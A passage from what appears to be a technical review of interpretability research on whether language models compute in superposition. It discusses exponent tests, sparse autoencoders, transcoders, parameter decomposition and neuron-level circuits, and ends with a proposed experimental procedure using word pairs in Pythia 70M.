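For the last step, let *x* and *y* be the amounts of the two directions in a push that just reaches the threshold. Each is a fraction of the amount that would be enough on its own, so the pure pushes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The fitted curve is

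*x*^*p* + *y*^*p* = 1

This is a superellipse, which is a circle when *p* is 2 and approaches a square as *p* increases. Only the overall size of the push matters on the circle, so a mixture of the two directions works as well as either one alone, whereas on the square each direction has its own threshold, which pushing in the other direction does not lower.

The difference is largest for an equal mixture. A push of length *r* contains *r*/√2 of each direction, so it reaches the threshold when 2(*r*/√2)^*p* = 1, or

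*r* = 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*)

This ratio is 1 when *p* is 2 and about 1.41 when *p* is very large. When *p* is 2.42, the average for contrastive directions, the ratio is 1.06. The mixture must then go 6% farther than a pure push, so it contains 75% of the amount each direction would need alone, instead of the 71% it would contain if *p* were 2.

Unlike the earlier tests, this one divides by each direction's own requirement. High sensitivity therefore doesn't raise a direction's score unless the direction is also more sensitive than its mixtures.

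### Why an exponent of 2 can't single out many features

The method assumes that the model's response to a push depends on the total of the features' contributions. Each contribution is the size of the push along that feature, raised to the power *p* and multiplied by a weight. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, if *p* is 2 and the weights are equal, the total is proportional to the sum of the squared projections, which is 1.5 for a push of length 1 in any direction. The response is therefore the same whether the push is along a feature or between two features.

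Unequal weights do not solve this problem. When *p* is 2, the sensitivity to different directions forms an ellipsoid, which has only as many axes as there are dimensions, so it can't have a separate peak for each feature if there are more features than dimensions. Even when there are no more features than dimensions, some mixtures of highly sensitive features will produce a stronger response than a less sensitive feature does.

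A larger exponent *p* helps because it shrinks small overlaps more than large ones. For a rough calculation, suppose a push in *d* dimensions is along one of *m* equally weighted features. That feature contributes 1. The push's overlap with each of the others is typically about 1/√*d*, so together they contribute about *m*/*d*^(*p*/2), ignoring a constant close to 1. The feature stands out clearly only if *m* is well below *d*^(*p*/2). With 4,000 dimensions, *d*^(*p*/2) is 4,000 when *p* is 2, about 23,000 when *p* is 2.42, and about 250,000 when *p* is 3.

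Taken literally, an exponent of 2.42 allows several times as many features as dimensions, but not millions of features. The true exponent could be higher, because the fit ignores small overlaps with other features, and many such overlaps would pull the measured exponent towards 2.

### Results in six models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried three kinds of candidate features in Gemma-2-9B:

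- 33 contrastive directions, for 14 concepts such as sentiment and tense, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Of the possible pairs, 318 were close enough to perpendicular to use.
- The 33 most active directions from an SAE's dictionary.
- MELBO directions, which come from a search for whatever pushes have the largest effect on later layers. (The name is short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors".) The search needs no labelled examples, and its directions often change a model's behaviour in ways people can interpret.

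There were also three controls. One used random directions, and another used principal components, the directions of greatest variation. The most demanding control averaged the differences between randomly paired texts, so its directions resembled contrastive ones except that they lacked a shared concept.

| Directions | Mean *p* | 95% interval | Median | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
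| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The last column follows from the formula for an equal mixture. The contrastive directions are clearly above all three controls, and the SAE directions are just above the controls. The evidence for the MELBO directions is weaker, since their interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps those of all three controls. The candidates' means are higher than their medians, so a minority of pairs with large exponents accounts for part of the effect.

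The contrastive result also held up in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts, the token position, the type of push and the measure of the response. One unresolved discrepancy is that most of the detailed results here come from a Gemma model, whereas Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as a notable exception to their findings on stable regions.

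The exponent also depends on the exact directions. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

To see what exponent the method gives when the features are known, they applied it to a toy network with 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features. The network receives two active features plus noise and has to remove the noise. Its connections are random, and only its input and output scales were tuned. The exponent for the true features was between 3 and 3.4, and was highest with the most features per neuron.

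Turning the directions until their cosine similarity with the true features was about 0.8 lowered the exponent to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for contrastive directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore think that 2.3 is probably a lower bound, and that the true features of a language model would have a higher exponent. This is plausible because an average over 30 or so prompt pairs is unlikely to match a feature exactly. But they put little weight on the toy network's specific values, and the network differs from a language model in many ways. For example, its neurons apply the cube of the tanh function, which turns an input of 0.1 into about 0.001, so they suppress small signals by design, while a language model would have to learn to do this.

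### Would dedicated neurons also pass?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that computation in superposition requires feature-specific error correction, so finding such correction in language models is evidence that they compute in superposition. This evidence is stronger if a model that doesn't compute this way would be likely to fail the test.

A layer without superposition could give every feature its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and its own neuron, which outputs ReLU(*x* − 1). A push along one feature changes the output once its length exceeds 1, while a push along an equal mixture of two features has no effect until its length exceeds 1.41. This behavior at the threshold is the limiting case in which *p* is infinite.

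The exponent is lower if the measurement requires a larger response. Suppose the output has to move by 5.7. A pure push must have length 6.7 to do this. A mixture of length *r* gives each of the two neurons an output of *r*/√2 − 1, so the combined movement is *r* − √2, and *r* has to be about 7.11. This is 6% longer than the pure push, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.42.

A model that only represents its features in superposition could also pass the test, since it benefits from error correction too. The paper's only toy network computes in superposition, so it shows that the method can detect error correction, but not that the method can tell shared neurons from dedicated ones. A toy network that stores features in superposition but computes with dedicated neurons would be a valuable control.

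The test also used only 33 contrastive directions in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, whereas the argument against an exponent of 2 is about models with more features than dimensions. A model could favour all 33 directions without any superposition. Testing more directions would help only partly, because several mechanisms are consistent with a layer that is much narrower than its number of features, as *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes in a theoretical analysis.

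The test could also miss models that use superposition only for short computations, because a single layer doesn't need error correction.

### Other reasons for a model to resist small pushes

Lawrence Chan, who helped develop the theory that predicts error correction, commented that the 2024 results would be expected even without superposition. Many slightly different texts should lead to the same prediction, so a model that predicts well has to be insensitive to small changes around real activations. If it also reads information along particular directions, changes along those directions will affect its output more than random changes, which have only a small component along any of them.

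Heimersheim agreed that plateaus don't distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that Chan's account doesn't explain how the model achieves this insensitivity. In a quick check, the difference between real and random directions disappeared when the push came at the twelfth layer instead of the second. This suggests that the difference comes from the layers in between rather than from the final conversion into probabilities.

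The June result partly answers Chan's objection. If later layers only read features linearly, the squared size of their response is a sum of squares, which gives an exponent of 2. An exponent above 2 requires something more, such as thresholds. But learned robustness could well involve thresholds, so it remains a possible explanation.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also suggest that later layers may instead return activations to the range that occurs with real text, without correcting features one by one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives this some support. They built artificial activations from SAE directions, matching real ones in how strongly and how often the features were active and in how similar the directions were to one another. Pushes towards these artificial activations produced the steepest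 change in output after 43 steps on average, closer to the 41 for real activations than to the 52 for random ones.

However, the plateaus around the artificial activations were weaker than those around real ones. If the model corrected each feature separately, the plateau around any sparse combination of true features should be as strong as those around real activations. Either the SAE directions don't quite match the model's features, or the strength of the plateau depends on whether the combination occurs in real text. Only the second explanation favours the view that the model returns activations to their usual range rather than correcting each feature separately.

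Contrastive directions lead from one kind of real text to another, so this account could also explain why the model responds to them. It explains mixtures less well. A mixture of two unrelated directions might lead to something the model has never seen, but many texts are about both poverty and women. Pushing Gemma towards a mixture of these two made it write about a homeless woman, yet the exponent for the pair was 2.40, close to the average. This is only one pair, and a proper test would compare pairs of concepts that often occur together with pairs that never do. A return to the usual range predicts a higher exponent for the pairs that never occur together.

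Layers may also correct one another for reasons unrelated to interference. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025) reports that in five of seven major families of open models, layers partly undo what the previous layer wrote. The paper proposes that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit. This correction acts on a small subspace of the activations and could make a model less sensitive to some pushes. But if it treated all directions within that subspace alike, it would not favour pure directions over mixtures.

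The measurements are therefore evidence against the view that a model's later layers respond to every direction in the same smooth way. They are much weaker evidence that neurons are shared rather than dedicated, because both kinds can have the thresholds that produce the effect.

### Directions that pass or fail unexpectedly

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features by searching for directions with high exponents, and tentatively concluded that this doesn't work. They found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They now think that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. If many such directions exist, the effect may be less specific to features than its name suggests, although random directions still average close to 2.

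SAE directions give mixed results. In the March report they mostly behaved like random directions, which the report took as evidence against SAEs finding the features a model computes with, but in June their average exponent was 2.28. These results are compatible because the March test measured how far one has to push along a single direction, while the June test measured whether mixtures need a longer push. A direction can be fairly insensitive and still be more sensitive than its mixtures. The choice of SAE may also matter, since Lee and Heimersheim found that directions from SAEs with fewer active entries had more influence on the output. Still, the theory predicts that features pass both tests, and SAE directions clearly passed only the June test.

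The most puzzling case is the J-lens, a method from Anthropic that assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. It is meant to show which intermediate results a model is holding in a kind of working memory. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda found the evidence for this working memory compelling and the J-lens a useful way to access it.

Replacing one J-lens direction with another can change a model's reasoning in specific ways. In an experiment from *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, Qwen3.6-27B had to find the least common multiple of 27 and 90. One way to find it is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor, 9, which gives 270. When the researchers replaced the direction for 9 with the one for 3, the model answered 810, the result of the same calculation with a divisor of 3.

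Ferreira da Silva nevertheless reported in a forum post that J-lens directions failed the exponent test in this model. The test used 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words at layer 36 of 64, and the results looked like those for directions that aren't features. Contrastive directions in the same model passed, so the test worked there. English words were harder to test because only one pair of directions was close enough to perpendicular, and getting more pairs required relaxing the limit on overlap. Ferreira da Silva concluded that the result should lower confidence in both the J-lens and the test.

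The two findings may be compatible. Pushing along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to a feature moves that feature half as much as an equal push along the feature itself, which may be enough to change an answer. In the toy network, a similarity of 0.8 was low enough to remove more than half of the exponent's excess over 2 in most cases, and poorer matches brought it closer to 2. J-lens directions could therefore be close enough to the model's features to change its answers, but too imprecise to give an exponent well above 2. The experiments also used different directions, for numbers in one and Chinese words in the other, so the arithmetic example doesn't show that a direction that failed the exponent test had a causal effect. Running both tests on the same directions would show whether the exponent test can miss directions that the model uses.

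## Rewriting a layer as a larger sparse network

If a layer that computes in superposition simulates a larger network with one neuron per function, researchers could try to recover that network and compare its number of neurons with the real layer's. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), transcoders and parameter decomposition all attempt something like this.

### Directions in a layer's output

The SAE result that did most to popularise the approach comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They collected the neurons' outputs on 8 billion tokens and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries to reproduce them. If *x* is the list of 512 outputs, an SAE computes

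*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ), and then *x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction for entry *i*, and *w*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ determine when the entry is active. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the *f*ᵢ, so only a few entries are active at a time.

Many of the entries had a clear meaning and matched no single neuron. Bricken and colleagues describe the layer as a "noisy simulation" of a much larger, sparser network. They don't take a position on whether the model really consists of these features or the features are just a convenient description. Their doubt is reasonable because SAEs with nearly random directions score almost as well as ordinary SAEs on several measures.

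Even real features may have come from the layer's input. An SAE also has a non-linear step of its own, so it can produce functions that the model never computed. Suppose a model stores "social" (*a*) and "security" (*b*) along two perpendicular directions of length 1 and never combines them. An SAE could reproduce this with one entry per word, which costs a penalty of 2 when both words are present. Three entries are cheaper:

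- "social" alone: ReLU(*a* − *b*)
- "security" alone: ReLU(*b* − *a*)
- both words: √2 · ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), with a direction halfway between the other two

This reproduces all four cases exactly, and the penalty for the full phrase drops from 2 to 1.41. The dictionary now has three entries for two dimensions, and one of them is an AND that exists only in the SAE. When an SAE has spare entries, the penalty favors adding one like this for any common phrase.

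### Imitating what the layer does

A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described early experiments with this idea. A common version computes

*ŷ* = *W*ₒᵤₜ · TopK(*W*ᵢₙ*x* + *b*ᵢₙ) + *b*ₒᵤₜ

where *x* is now the layer's input, *ŷ* is the predicted output, and TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A transcoder therefore has much the same form as an MLP layer, but it's wider and sparser. As Anthropic pointed out, its weights connect directly to the residual stream on both sides, which makes it easier to follow a circuit from one layer to the next.

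The hand-wired layer with 1,000 neurons and 4,950 ANDs simulates a larger network of 4,950 neurons, each computing ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) for one pair. Ideally, a transcoder of that width would learn exactly these neurons. Even then, it would not match the layer perfectly, because the layer also produces false signals when unrelated features are active. A transcoder can therefore have found the right network despite some error, as long as the error matches the false signals that the layer's weights predict.

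Transcoders, like SAEs, can also combine words into a single entry just because this reduces the number of active entries. An entry for "social security" would do so even if the layer's output for the phrase were just the sum of its outputs for "social" and "security". To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to show that the output for the phrase differs from that sum. The non-linear excess from the study of athletes' names measures the same kind of difference.

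Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested SAEs and transcoders on a language model whose MLP layers already have the form that transcoders assume. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active contribute at any token. They trained the model on simple children's stories, then trained an SAE and a transcoder on its middle layer, giving both the correct width and the correct number of active entries.

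| Method | Error in the layer's output | Average similarity to the true output directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The second measure takes the closest match for each true neuron and averages the cosine similarities. Random directions would score about 0.24, so both methods did better than chance, and the transcoder did better than the other method. But the transcoder's score of 0.709 is roughly the cosine of 45 degrees, so its neurons resemble the true ones only loosely on average, even though it reproduced about 99% of the output. The average may combine good matches for common neurons with poor ones for rare neurons. Either way, a small reconstruction error doesn't show that a transcoder has recovered the right larger network, even when its size is exactly right.

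Korznikov and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which Anthropic had listed as an open problem in 2024. They trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the wide sparse one and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. This may be the closest anyone has come to producing computation in superposition on natural language, although the researchers induced it by training one layer to copy another. The figure of 150 doesn't show how accurately each sparse neuron's contribution can be read from the dense layer. If most contributions can't be read accurately enough to use, the dense layer has mixed the functions together rather than computed them all.

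It is also unclear whether each sparse neuron performs a single function. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by forcing activations to be sparse, but this didn't work. They explain why with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.82 if the neuron fires for one feature and 0.69 if it fires for two, so minimizing the loss favors a neuron with two meanings. The neurons in the sparse model do seem clearer than usual, since a language model could use their descriptions to tell active from inactive examples with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicts text equally well.

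### What the remaining error can hide

Researchers usually judge a transcoder by how much of the variance in the layer's output it fails to explain, and by how much worse the model's predictions get when the transcoder replaces the layer. The second measure can be misleading if the transcoder adapts to the conditions of the test.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71, and replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders trained to preserve the model's predictions. When each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training, the loss rose by as little as 0.18. When it received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 3. Transcoders trained with those errors present did badly without them. Faithful copies of the layers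 should work reasonably well in both conditions, and neither set did. Transcoders each trained to replace one layer on its own were more robust, but using all four together still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99.

Errors can be large for SAEs too. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-entry SAE. The model then performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

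The variance that a transcoder leaves unexplained matters because rare functions, which are best suited to sharing neurons, contribute very little to the total variance. Suppose a phrase occurs once in a million tokens and accounts for 5% of the variance in a layer's output when it does occur. Omitting it raises the overall error by 0.000005 percentage points. A transcoder could omit a million such phrases and still explain 95% of the variance.

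### Connections that nobody intended

Even with a perfect list of features, it would be hard to describe how they connect. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study connections that exist only because feature directions overlap. The three features at 120 degrees provide a small example. Suppose the next layer has a reader for each feature and is meant to pass every feature on unchanged. Multiplying the stored directions by the readers' directions gives the effective connections:

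| Stored feature | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Only the 1s serve a purpose. The −0.5s are interference weights, which affect what the network computes but would not exist in a larger network with a separate dimension for each feature.

A large model has many interference weights, each of them small. With 20,000 features in random directions in 4,000 dimensions, each reader has one intended connection of weight 1 and 19,999 accidental ones with a typical size of 0.016. If 100 features are active, the accidental signals add up to about 0.16, so a researcher tracing a single prompt can often ignore them. But a general account of the circuit has to cover all 20,000 connections, and the squared accidental weights add up to five times the squared intended weight.

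Discarding small weights would solve this only if all the intended connections were large. The largest accidental weight is about 0.07 in size, so any intended connection weaker than that can't be distinguished from the accidental ones by size. Olah and colleagues built a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions in which the two kinds of weights overlap this way.

In principle, one can remove each connection in turn and keep only those whose removal makes the model worse. With 10 million features, this would mean testing 100 trillion connections. Measures that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect over many inputs, worked fairly well for finding the most important weights in the toy model. Comparing it with a second trained model also helps, since the intended connections tended to recur while the accidental ones changed. The researchers call their results very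 preliminary, but they suspect that interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general rather than one prompt at a time.

Interference weights like those in the table are evidence only of representation in superposition, because the overlap arises in the stored vector between two layers. An accidental connection that passes through a shared neuron, like the false signals in the hand-wired layer, would be evidence of computation in superposition. A transcoder alone can't show such a connection, because it replaces the layer's neurons with its own.

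### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition leaves the original neurons in place. Braun and colleagues trained the disputed 50-neuron network to test an early method of this kind. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) improved on that method and recovered the known feature directions in toy models of superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues then applied a later version to all of their four-layer language model except the token embeddings.

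The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece is the outer product of two vectors, so it reads one direction and writes another. Training has four aims:

1. The pieces should add up to the original weights.
2. Only a few pieces should be necessary at any token. A second network estimates which ones are.
3. Removing the unnecessary pieces, partly or fully and in any combination, should leave the model's predictions unchanged. Training tests random combinations as well as ones that an adversarial search selects to do as much damage as possible.
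4. Pieces should be simple. An extra penalty on pieces that are necessary very often encourages the method to split a piece that does several jobs.

Without the third aim, the method could create a separate piece for every training text and mark only that piece as necessary, which would reproduce the predictions without explaining them. The third aim requires all combinations to work, so the pieces created for other texts may remain switched on, and they would ruin the output.

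A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can return more pieces than neurons, but in practice it returned fewer. The model has 12,288 neurons. Its 24 decomposed matrices had room for 38,912 pieces and used 9,972, of which about 205 were necessary at a typical token. The number in use also seems to depend on the model rather than on the researchers' settings. When they varied the available room from half to four times the original amount, it stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count. Transcoders, by contrast, used most of their entries at both sizes tested.

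This doesn't rule out computation in superposition, because a layer can compute more functions than it has pieces. In the hand-wired layer, the input weights split naturally into 100 pieces, one for each feature, and each piece writes to that feature's codeword. The 4,950 ANDs come from pairs of pieces that write to the same neurons. These extra functions would add pieces only in the output weights, where each AND that separately affects later layers needs its own piece. Two of the four layers in the language model had only 848 and 1,943 pieces in use across all six of their matrices, so their output weights can't contain more pieces than the 3,072 neurons in each layer. The other two layers had totals of 3,709 and 3,472, which leaves little room for more than 3,072 pieces in the output weights.

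The decomposition could also have missed many functions. The figure of 9,972 excludes pieces with an average importance below one in a million. Keeping only the pieces marked as necessary raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had passed after about 12% of its training. The lost functions may well include some that handle rare phrases and names.

Two kinds of sharing would make the method undercount. In the first, described by Olah and colleagues, two features share one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative values. The model can double both with a single weight of 2, whereas the larger network would have two such weights. Bushnaq and colleagues saw some pieces that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations depending on the sign of the input. They also discuss an example of the second kind, a hand-built model with 64 circuits in layers of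 width 21, where groups of eight circuits share neurons in a way that merges their weights into one piece. The fourth aim is meant to separate these circuits, but it's unclear how well it does so in a real model.

The strictest form of the adversarial test would reject a correct decomposition of a model that computes in superposition. Idle circuits in such a model each add a little noise, which mostly cancels. If 10,000 idle circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a result, the total is typically about 1. An adversary that removes every negative contribution leaves a total of about 50, which could easily change the prediction. To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the model with one combination of removals for a whole batch of texts, so the adversary can't adapt to the noise in each text. Even then, a longer search severely damaged the predictions. Their KL divergence from the original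 predictions, which is 0 when the two are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. This could be due to remaining noise or to flaws in the decomposition.

The neurons are still there, so one can also check which pieces share them. In a preliminary measurement, Bushnaq and colleagues scored each pair of pieces by multiplying how much their weights reach the same neurons by how often both are strongly active together. In the first layer, most pairs scored low, and many of the high scores came from closely related pieces or from a few pieces that interacted with almost everything. The researchers argue that there is good reason for unrelated circuits not to interfere with each other. However, a low score could mean either that two pieces use different neurons or that they use the same neurons at different times. Efficient computation in superposition would look like the second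 case, so reporting the two quantities separately would be more informative.

Larger models have required a different approach. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. They use features of the activations to decide when each piece is active, and train the pieces to reproduce the output of that matrix. When a language model had to spot the odd one out among five examples, it succeeded 62% of the time for their pieces of Gemma-2-2B, and 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, for pieces found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Cao and colleagues' method scales better, but it drops the requirement that unnecessary pieces be removable in any combination. It also fixes the number of pieces in advance, at 24,576 for a GPT-2 matrix that feeds 3,072 neurons, so that number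 is not evidence of how many functions the layer computes.

A network with a known answer would help calibrate these methods. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim said they would use their 50-neuron network to test parameter decomposition. A method suited to finding computation in superposition should recover the network's 100 codewords.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

All three methods assume that individual neurons are the wrong units for describing a model. Arora and colleagues challenge this assumption with the same neuron-tracing method they used for the "Texas" circuit. Their main experiment tests whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, to rank the neurons by their estimated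 effect on the verb, then tested the highest-ranked neurons on 40 new pairs.

A good circuit should preserve the model's preference for the right verb when everything outside the circuit is replaced with its average activation, and replacing the circuit itself should remove that preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuits made of SAE entries needed to be about as large. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used an MLP layer's outputs instead of its neurons' activations, and circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. In a separate experiment on state capitals, changing one neuron's activity switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

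This is good evidence against one form of sharing, a dense code like the one small networks learned for pairwise ANDs, in which every neuron contributes to every function. If the model computed verb agreement that way, 200 neurons would not be enough. But verb agreement is useful in almost every sentence, so it is one of the functions most likely to have its own neurons.

As with the "Texas" circuit, the small size is compatible with many tasks sharing the same neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, enough for about 2,300 circuits of 200 neurons each with no overlap. If the model had 100,000 such circuits, each neuron would belong to about 44 of them on average. Yet two circuits chosen at random would share only 0.09 neurons on average, so a comparison of a few tasks would usually find no overlap. Real circuits probably overlap more, since many tasks have steps in common, but a neuron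 that performs the same step in two tasks still has only one function. To find neurons with different functions in different tasks, researchers would have to start from one neuron and look for unrelated tasks that depend on it.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that transcoders often reproduce individual neurons. The paper examined 13 published transcoders for entries whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, such entries accounted for 58% to 83% of all activity, depending on model size. They were rare in early layers.

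They also built a simpler replacement for the layers, which keeps only the most active neurons at each token, typically about 50, and corrects the output with one linear map. This replacement preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layer's output less accurately. Some of the output that transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the predictions.

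The entries that don't match a neuron are more interesting for superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that these entries correspond to anything in the layer, because they vary more between training runs, have weights that stay closer to their random starting values, and are worse at predicting how the layer responds to small changes in its input. The last comparison somewhat favours neurons, because they are parts of the layer itself.

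The variation between runs is less clear-cut than their conclusion suggests. They trained transcoders of several widths on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the entries that closely matched an entry from a second run:

| Entries in the transcoder | Entries that recur | Of these, match one neuron | Match no single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
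| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

In the widest transcoder, more than half of the recurring entries match no single neuron. These may be functions that several neurons compute together. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately, as in this study. The 22,000 recurring entries only slightly outnumber these units, and some may be duplicates or functions that an earlier layer computed. An entry can also recur because both transcoders found the same convenient combination of words.

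Word pairs show the largest difference between transcoders and neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text, such as "social security", and selected the best single transcoder entry and the best single neuron for each. The text that most strongly activated the transcoder entry contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. But the selected neurons still separated the phrases from other text well, with an average ROC AUC of 0.988.

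We would expect this if models detect word pairs with shared neurons, but also if each neuron detects one of the two words and the transcoder combines them. Another result from the same study slightly favours sharing. In a version of Gemma 4 that has many more neurons but uses only a small fraction of them at each token, the best neuron's strongest activation was on the right phrase 20.1% of the time. If models share neurons between phrases because they have too few, extra neurons should allow more phrases to have their own. But this is only one model, it differs from the others in other ways too, and the study did not test whether any of its neurons computed the pairing.

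## A procedure for establishing a clear case

Researchers have found different parts of the evidence for computation in superposition in different models and for different functions. A clear case would require all the parts for one set of functions in one layer. The eight criteria below describe a way to collect them. The running example is a set of 5,000 word pairs, such as "social security", in a single 2,048-neuron layer of Pythia 70M. Nobody has run this experiment, and its pass marks are judgement calls.

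| | Criterion | Pass mark in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The functions are chosen in advance and are non-linear in the layer's input | The best readout of the input has a non-linear excess of at most 0.2 |
| 2 | The layer computes them | Average readouts of the neurons are within 0.1 of the right values, and the right pair has the highest readout in 95% of texts |
| 3 | Their codewords overlap | Most neurons belong to the codewords of several unrelated pairs |
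| 4 | There are more functions than neurons | More than 2,048 pairs meet the criteria, or *k* neurons are enough for more than *k* pairs |
| 5 | The weights predict the false signals | Predicted and measured signals have a correlation of at least 0.7 |
| 6 | Changing a codeword changes only the predicted functions | Six neurons produce at least 60% of the effect of the whole layer |
| 7 | Later layers use the results | At least 184 of 400 randomly chosen pairs pass every test |
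| 8 | Controls fail | Nonsense pairs, shuffled weights and dedicated neurons do not pass |

### Choosing the functions

| Task | Functions available | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | Many thousands | Only one pair can end at each token | Attention may do part of the work |
| Facts about people | Many thousands | A wrong answer is easy to see in the output | Several layers take part, and it is unclear what counts as one function |
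| Two-digit addition | 199 answers | The right answer is known for every input | The model may use a general method |
| Chess positions | 768 combinations of piece and square | The state of the board is known exactly | There are fewer functions than neurons |

Word pairs are probably the best choice. A neuron needs only two clear signals to detect one, the previous token and the current token, so its activation can rise sharply when both are present. Gurnee and colleagues contrast this with recognising French, which may require adding up many weak clues, leaving no clear gap between "present" and "absent". They expect sharing neurons to be harder still for features that vary continuously, because a small true value looks the same as interference from a large value of an unrelated feature.

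Arithmetic has too few functions to provide a clear case. Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 gives 10,000 questions but only 199 different answers. A network may also find the answers without treating each sum separately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms. Counting each sum as a separate function would have overestimated how much that network computed.

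Facts, by contrast, are plentiful, but in the study of athletes' sports, the model needed five layers to get from a name to an answer. In addition, a layer that passes on only the sport computes just three functions, one for each sport.

### Choosing the model

According to Sharkey and colleagues, a good model for this kind of research is open, takes little compute to run and is representative of other models, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starting points. The Pythia models have public weights and training data, and the 70M version takes very little compute to run. It also has the fewest neurons per layer of the seven models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, so its features should have the greatest need to share neurons. Switching off a single neuron had a much larger effect in this model than in the largest of the seven, which makes the effects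 of interventions easier to measure.

The best layer to test is layer 1, the first in which a Pythia model's neurons can combine two words. It also contains neuron 111, which fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Gurnee and colleagues used an early release of the Pythia models. The models have since been updated, so anyone looking for the same neurons needs that early release.

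Researchers could instead study a model trained to have mostly zero weights. It has far fewer connections to trace, and they might be able to read the codewords directly from its weights. But a neuron that serves 15 word pairs has to respond to as many as 30 words, which usually takes many nonzero weights. Training that removes weights therefore discourages neurons from being shared in the way researchers are looking for. Finding computation in superposition in such a model would be strong evidence that language models can learn it, but failing to find it would be only weak evidence that ordinary models don't.

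### Separating the layer's work from its input

For criterion 1, researchers should choose the list of word pairs before looking at any neurons, because otherwise they could search a much longer list and keep the pairs that happened to work. Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common word pairs and removed those in which either word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more. Applying the same filter to a longer list could supply 5,000 pairs.

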